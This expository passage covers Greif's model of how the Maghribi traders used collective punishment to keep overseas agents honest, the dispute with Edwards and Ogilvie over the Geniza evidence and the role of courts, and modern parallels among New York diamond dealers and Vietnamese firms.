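Suppose that cheating brings in 10, an agent without a job earns 1 per period, the discount factor δ is 0.9, one job in ten ends by chance each period, and half of the honest agents without a job find one each period. If nobody hires a cheat, an agent who cheats gets 10 now and 1 in every later period. The later earnings are worth 9 today, so cheating is worth 19 in total. Honesty must be worth at least as much, which requires a wage of 1.97. If only the cheated merchant refuses to rehire the agent, the wage has to be 6.36.

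The table gives the lowest wage that keeps an agent honest, calculated directly from these equations. Each row after the first changes one number in the example.

| | Nobody hires a cheat | Only the cheated merchant refuses | A known cheat, if nobody else would hire him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.97 | 6.36 | 3.52 |
| Less patient agents (δ = 0.8) | 2.92 | 6.76 | 3.84 |
| Earnings of 3 without a post | 3.76 | 7.17 | 6.76 |
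| Posts harder to find (*h* = 0.2) | 2.13 | 4.17 | 3.52 |
| Posts never end by chance (*s* = 0) | 1.90 | 5.95 | 1.90 |

In some cases, merchants will hire agents only if they all refuse to deal with cheats. Suppose a merchant makes 12 from an honest agent's work, before wages, and 7 by trading without an agent. The merchant can then afford a wage of up to 5. In the original example, that is enough to keep the agent honest if nobody hires a cheat, but not if only the cheated merchant refuses.

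Collective refusal matters less when jobs are hard to find. The wage needed to keep agents honest without collective refusal then falls from 6.36 to 4.17, because a cheat faces a long wait for a new job even if new employers don't know about the cheating. The wait between partners has the same effect in the models where players may leave.

### Why a merchant avoids someone else's cheat

Refusing a known cheat is in a merchant's own interest, even if he doesn't care about other merchants' losses. An honest agent whose post ends by chance will probably find another one soon, but a known cheat will not, so he has less to lose by cheating again. In the example, a merchant has to pay a known cheat 3.52 to keep him honest, compared with 1.97 for an honest agent, which leaves the merchant about 8.5 of the 12 instead of about 10. Offering to work for less wouldn't help the cheat, because a lower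 wage would give him more reason to steal.

The last row of the table shows that this argument depends on posts sometimes ending by chance. If they never did, the cheat and the honest agent would need the same wage, and merchants would have no reason to prefer either. The argument also depends on a supply of honest agents, because in the example hiring a known cheat is still better than the 7 from trading without an agent.

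Merchants also shun a cheat only if they expect others to shun him, because that expectation makes him more expensive to hire. If they expect others to hire him, he costs no more than anyone else, and nobody has a reason to refuse. Greif thinks that the Maghribis expected each other to shun cheats and the merchants of Genoa expected each other to hire them, and he traces the difference to their cultures.

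Harbord pointed out that the model explains why other merchants avoid a cheat but not why the cheated merchant dismisses him. If the other merchants did not see the cheating, the agent's prospects elsewhere are unchanged, so employing him costs no more than employing a replacement. If finding a new agent costs anything, the merchant would then keep him, and agents who foresaw this would always cheat.

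Harbord's solution draws on Greif's account of the traders, who shunned a cheat only until he compensated the victim. In Harbord's version of the model, a cheat pays at least what he gained, because he would lose more by being shut out for good. Letting agents return also preserves the supply of honest ones when merchants sometimes accuse someone by mistake. Permanent exclusion would gradually use up that supply, and trade would collapse.

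But a merchant who can expect compensation has a reason to accuse an honest agent. Harbord suggests that another Maghribi custom discouraged false accusations by allowing any trader to cheat a merchant whom others had accused of cheating.

The model also has merchants pay their agents a wage, but about three-quarters of Maghribi agency relations were "formal friendships", in which traders sold goods for each other without pay. An agent's reward was the other trader's help with his own goods, which he could lose by cheating.

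### The letters from Cairo

The evidence comes from the Geniza, a store of old papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. Jews there kept worn-out religious texts and commercial letters because the papers might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents on known traders, mostly letters between merchants and agents.

*The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) cites an estimate that about 15% of the letters' content concerns other traders' behaviour, more than any subject except the reporting of transactions. By contrast, a historian who studied thousands of letters in the archive of a sixteenth-century Genoese merchant family found none that told outsiders the details of a deal. The Genoese letters were written five centuries later, but Greif argues that Genoese merchants were equally secretive earlier.

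He also gives a reason for the difference. A merchant who hopes for a court judgment may prefer to keep quiet, because an agent who still has other employers can pay what he owes. Where merchants rely on reputation instead, a merchant gains by telling everyone about the cheating, because the agent will then want to settle.

The model predicts that merchants will prefer agents from their own group, because an outsider does not expect other members to hire him later and so must be paid more to stay honest. By Greif's count, only about 2% of the agents were Muslim, although Jews and Muslims cooperated widely in other kinds of business. In Genoa, by contrast, at least 18% of the money that merchants traded through agents abroad between 1155 and 1164 went to non-Genoese agents. A rule against cheats thus also kept out people who had never cheated anyone, much as strangers are treated worse because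 of what others have done in the models with opening rounds of defection.

The model also predicts that merchants will tend to hire other merchants as agents. Merchants are safer to employ because they have money tied up with other traders, who can withhold it if they cheat. Among the Maghribis, 71% of people who traded repeatedly acted as both merchant and agent, compared with 21% in mid-twelfth-century Genoa. This fits the model, but it could also follow from a custom of exchanging favours that arose for other reasons.

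### Five disputed cases

Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reread the letters and found no example showing that a coalition had existed. In their view, the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents, and some also had a network of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts informally. Greif replied to their readings of five cases one by one.

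Greif's strongest case is that of Abūn ben Sadaqa in Jerusalem. People accused him of embezzling money from a Maghribi elder. He complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and wrote that nobody in the region would go into business with him. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the accusation came up in a court of law and involved robbing the government, and that the victim may not have been a trader. Greif answers that the word translated as "court" meant any place where people gathered, and that Abūn only feared trouble with the authorities.

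Whichever reading of the accusation is right, people whom Abūn had not harmed avoided him, though the evidence for this is largely his own complaint. Greif's earlier claim that merchants as far away as Sicily dropped him is less well supported, because it relies on the inference that an associate, who may have been in Alexandria, told his relatives in Sicily. The historian Jessica Goldberg concluded that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network. If so, merchants could remain excluded even after they were cleared.

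In the second strong case, from around 1040, a merchant in Fustat accused his Tunisian agent, Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, of failing to send the revenue from a sale. Yaḥyā wrote that people became hostile and that those who owed money would not pay. Edwards and Ogilvie connect the hostility to a separate legal claim and the debts to his father's estate. Greif shows that the same merchant also brought the legal claim, and that Yaḥyā was responsible for his father's debts.

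The merchant had already appealed to a court several times without success, and he threatened to publicise the matter among Jewish communities from east to west. Yaḥyā said he wanted to clear his name. This supports Greif, but the debtors saved money by not paying, so their conduct does not show that traders would accept a loss to punish a cheat. The legal papers may also have helped spread the news.

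The other three cases carry less weight:

- Samḥūn ben Da'ud complained that letters condemning him had reached everyone. Edwards and Ogilvie follow a translation in which the letters reached everyone in his own city. Either way, information spread, but the letter does not show that anyone stopped trading with him.
- Maymūn ben Khalfa defended another merchant's agent in Palermo and wrote that the conflict worried everybody. Greif sees this as concern for the agent's standing, while Edwards and Ogilvie think that the agent represented many merchants, who would naturally be worried.
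- Khallūf ben Mūsā sold an associate's pepper cheaply and later sold his own for more. He shared the gain, although the law did not require it and he planned to do less business with the man. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to end a partnership smoothly, and point to a later lawsuit. Greif replies that the lawsuit came 12 years later and concerned the accounts.

The cases show that news of misconduct travelled and that people outside a dispute sometimes acted on it, but not that the whole group regularly refused to hire cheats. Greif responds partly with the theoretical argument that an effective threat is rarely carried out. He accepts that this argument alone can't establish that the threat existed, so he also turns to the indirect evidence.

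### How much the courts did

Greif claimed that courts did little to keep the traders' overseas agents honest, but never that the traders avoided courts. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, he describes how his critics' position changed over three versions of their paper. In 2008 they held that the legal system was the main means of enforcement, and in 2009 that it worked alongside reputation. By 2012 they thought that nobody could determine the legal system's relative importance from the surviving documents.

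Greif's counts suggest that courts played a small role. He found at most four legal disputes over agency among Maghribis in all the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite, though the two leading traders of the century had more than 550 associates between them. Of the 745 documents in Gil's main collection, at most six are court documents about trade disputes. Courts were also slow. In a case from 1085, a merchant with no written contract had waited about ten years for an account from a partner who kept eluding him.

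However, a low count of court cases has the same problem as evidence for an exit threat. Greif himself points out that a court that deters cheating and a court that nobody uses will both hear few cases. The surviving papers may also be unrepresentative. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that records from Muslim courts, written in Arabic script, were less likely to end up in a synagogue's store. Greif replies that many Arabic documents did, including plenty of legal business about property, marriage and debts.

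Islam (2023) describes a letter of 1030 in which Shelomo ben Yehuda, a leading Jewish authority in Palestine, complained that Jews were turning to Islamic courts and that he could not stop them. The letter shows that Muslim courts were a real option, but not that merchants used them against agents. Harbord quotes a report that fits Greif's account less well. Joseph Lebdi collected goods from other merchants for a voyage to India in 1097, lost much of them in a shipwreck and other misfortunes, and faced many lawsuits on his return, which the report presents as natural. Lebdi's voyage came late in the period and went beyond the Mediterranean, so it may not reflect earlier habits.

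Courts and reputation also overlapped. Traders often served as lay judges in the Jewish courts, and hearings made accusations public. Goldberg (2012) describes the merchants as using both personal gossip and legal mechanisms. Both sides accept this but disagree about which mattered more. The letters suggest that reputation did in everyday dealings with agents, but they don't show how far the courts supported it.

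Greif knows of seven cases in which people escaped their obligations by fleeing to another country, where they could start again. He observes that agents in the court cases seem to have cheated when it was especially profitable. One made a large profit by trading with Byzantine merchants, and another was carrying a large sum when he took up alchemy. This matches the row of the table in which better earnings elsewhere nearly double the wage needed to keep an agent honest. The letters cover too few people over time to show whether shunned agents became honest.

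The Genoese had other ways to deter cheating. Notaries recorded their contracts, courts heard disputes over agents, and wives co-signed some loans so that their property could serve as security. Italian merchants also formed family firms that employed agents for long periods. In the table, removing chance separations lowers the wage by 0.41 if only the cheated merchant refuses a cheat, but by 0.07 if everyone does. Long employment was therefore worth more to merchants who could not count on others to shun a cheat.

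### Diamond dealers and their arbitrators

Modern diamond dealers have combined reputation with formal rules. In *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), Lisa Bernstein studied the Diamond Dealers Club in New York, whose members trade valuable stones on credit, often by verbal agreement. Members promise to take disputes with each other to the club's arbitrators instead of the courts. The arbitrators can order payment, impose fines, and suspend or expel a member.

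The club officially keeps a judgment secret as long as the loser complies, which gives him a reason to pay quickly. Paying also lets him go on trading, as compensation does in Harbord's model. If he does not pay, the club and the other diamond exchanges in its world federation post his picture and a notice of the unpaid debt, so he can't easily start again in another city.

The arbitrators also decide whether someone cheated before the club tells other members to be wary of him. Yaḥyā's debtors, by contrast, stopped paying him before anyone had settled the accusation. Dealers still gossip, but gossip is no longer their only source of information.

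Dealers who cheat risk more than exclusion from the club. New York courts will enforce the arbitrators' awards, and many dealers in Bernstein's study also belonged to close-knit Orthodox Jewish communities, where a bad reputation could hurt them outside business too. We therefore can't tell from her account how honest the dealers would be if losing trading partners were the only penalty.

### Credit between Vietnamese firms

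In *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam* (1999), John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff studied a place without such a club. They used a mid-1990s survey of private firms, few of whose managers expected a court to help them enforce a contract. A supplier who delivers goods before the customer pays takes the same kind of risk as a merchant who hands goods to an agent, so McMillan and Woodruff treated the amount of credit a firm gave a customer as a sign of trust.

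Firms gave more credit to customers who would find it hard to switch to another supplier, to customers they had dealt with for longer, and to those they had checked beforehand or found through business networks.

Suppliers kept giving extra credit to customers they met through business contacts, even after learning about those customers from their own dealings. McMillan and Woodruff took this as a sign that the networks also helped to punish customers who defaulted, since the advantage should have faded if the contacts had only supplied better information. The evidence is indirect, because the survey compared existing relationships. Long-standing customers may get more credit partly because suppliers have already dropped the unreliable ones.

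In *Dispute Prevention without Courts in Vietnam*, from the same year, McMillan and Woodruff found that retaliation was milder than in repeated-game models. Firms often renegotiated with a customer who had broken an agreement, and other firms only sometimes joined in the punishment. News travelled through business contacts, without a shared record or posted notices, so a customer shut out by one network could still approach suppliers who had not heard. Firms therefore investigated new customers before giving them credit.
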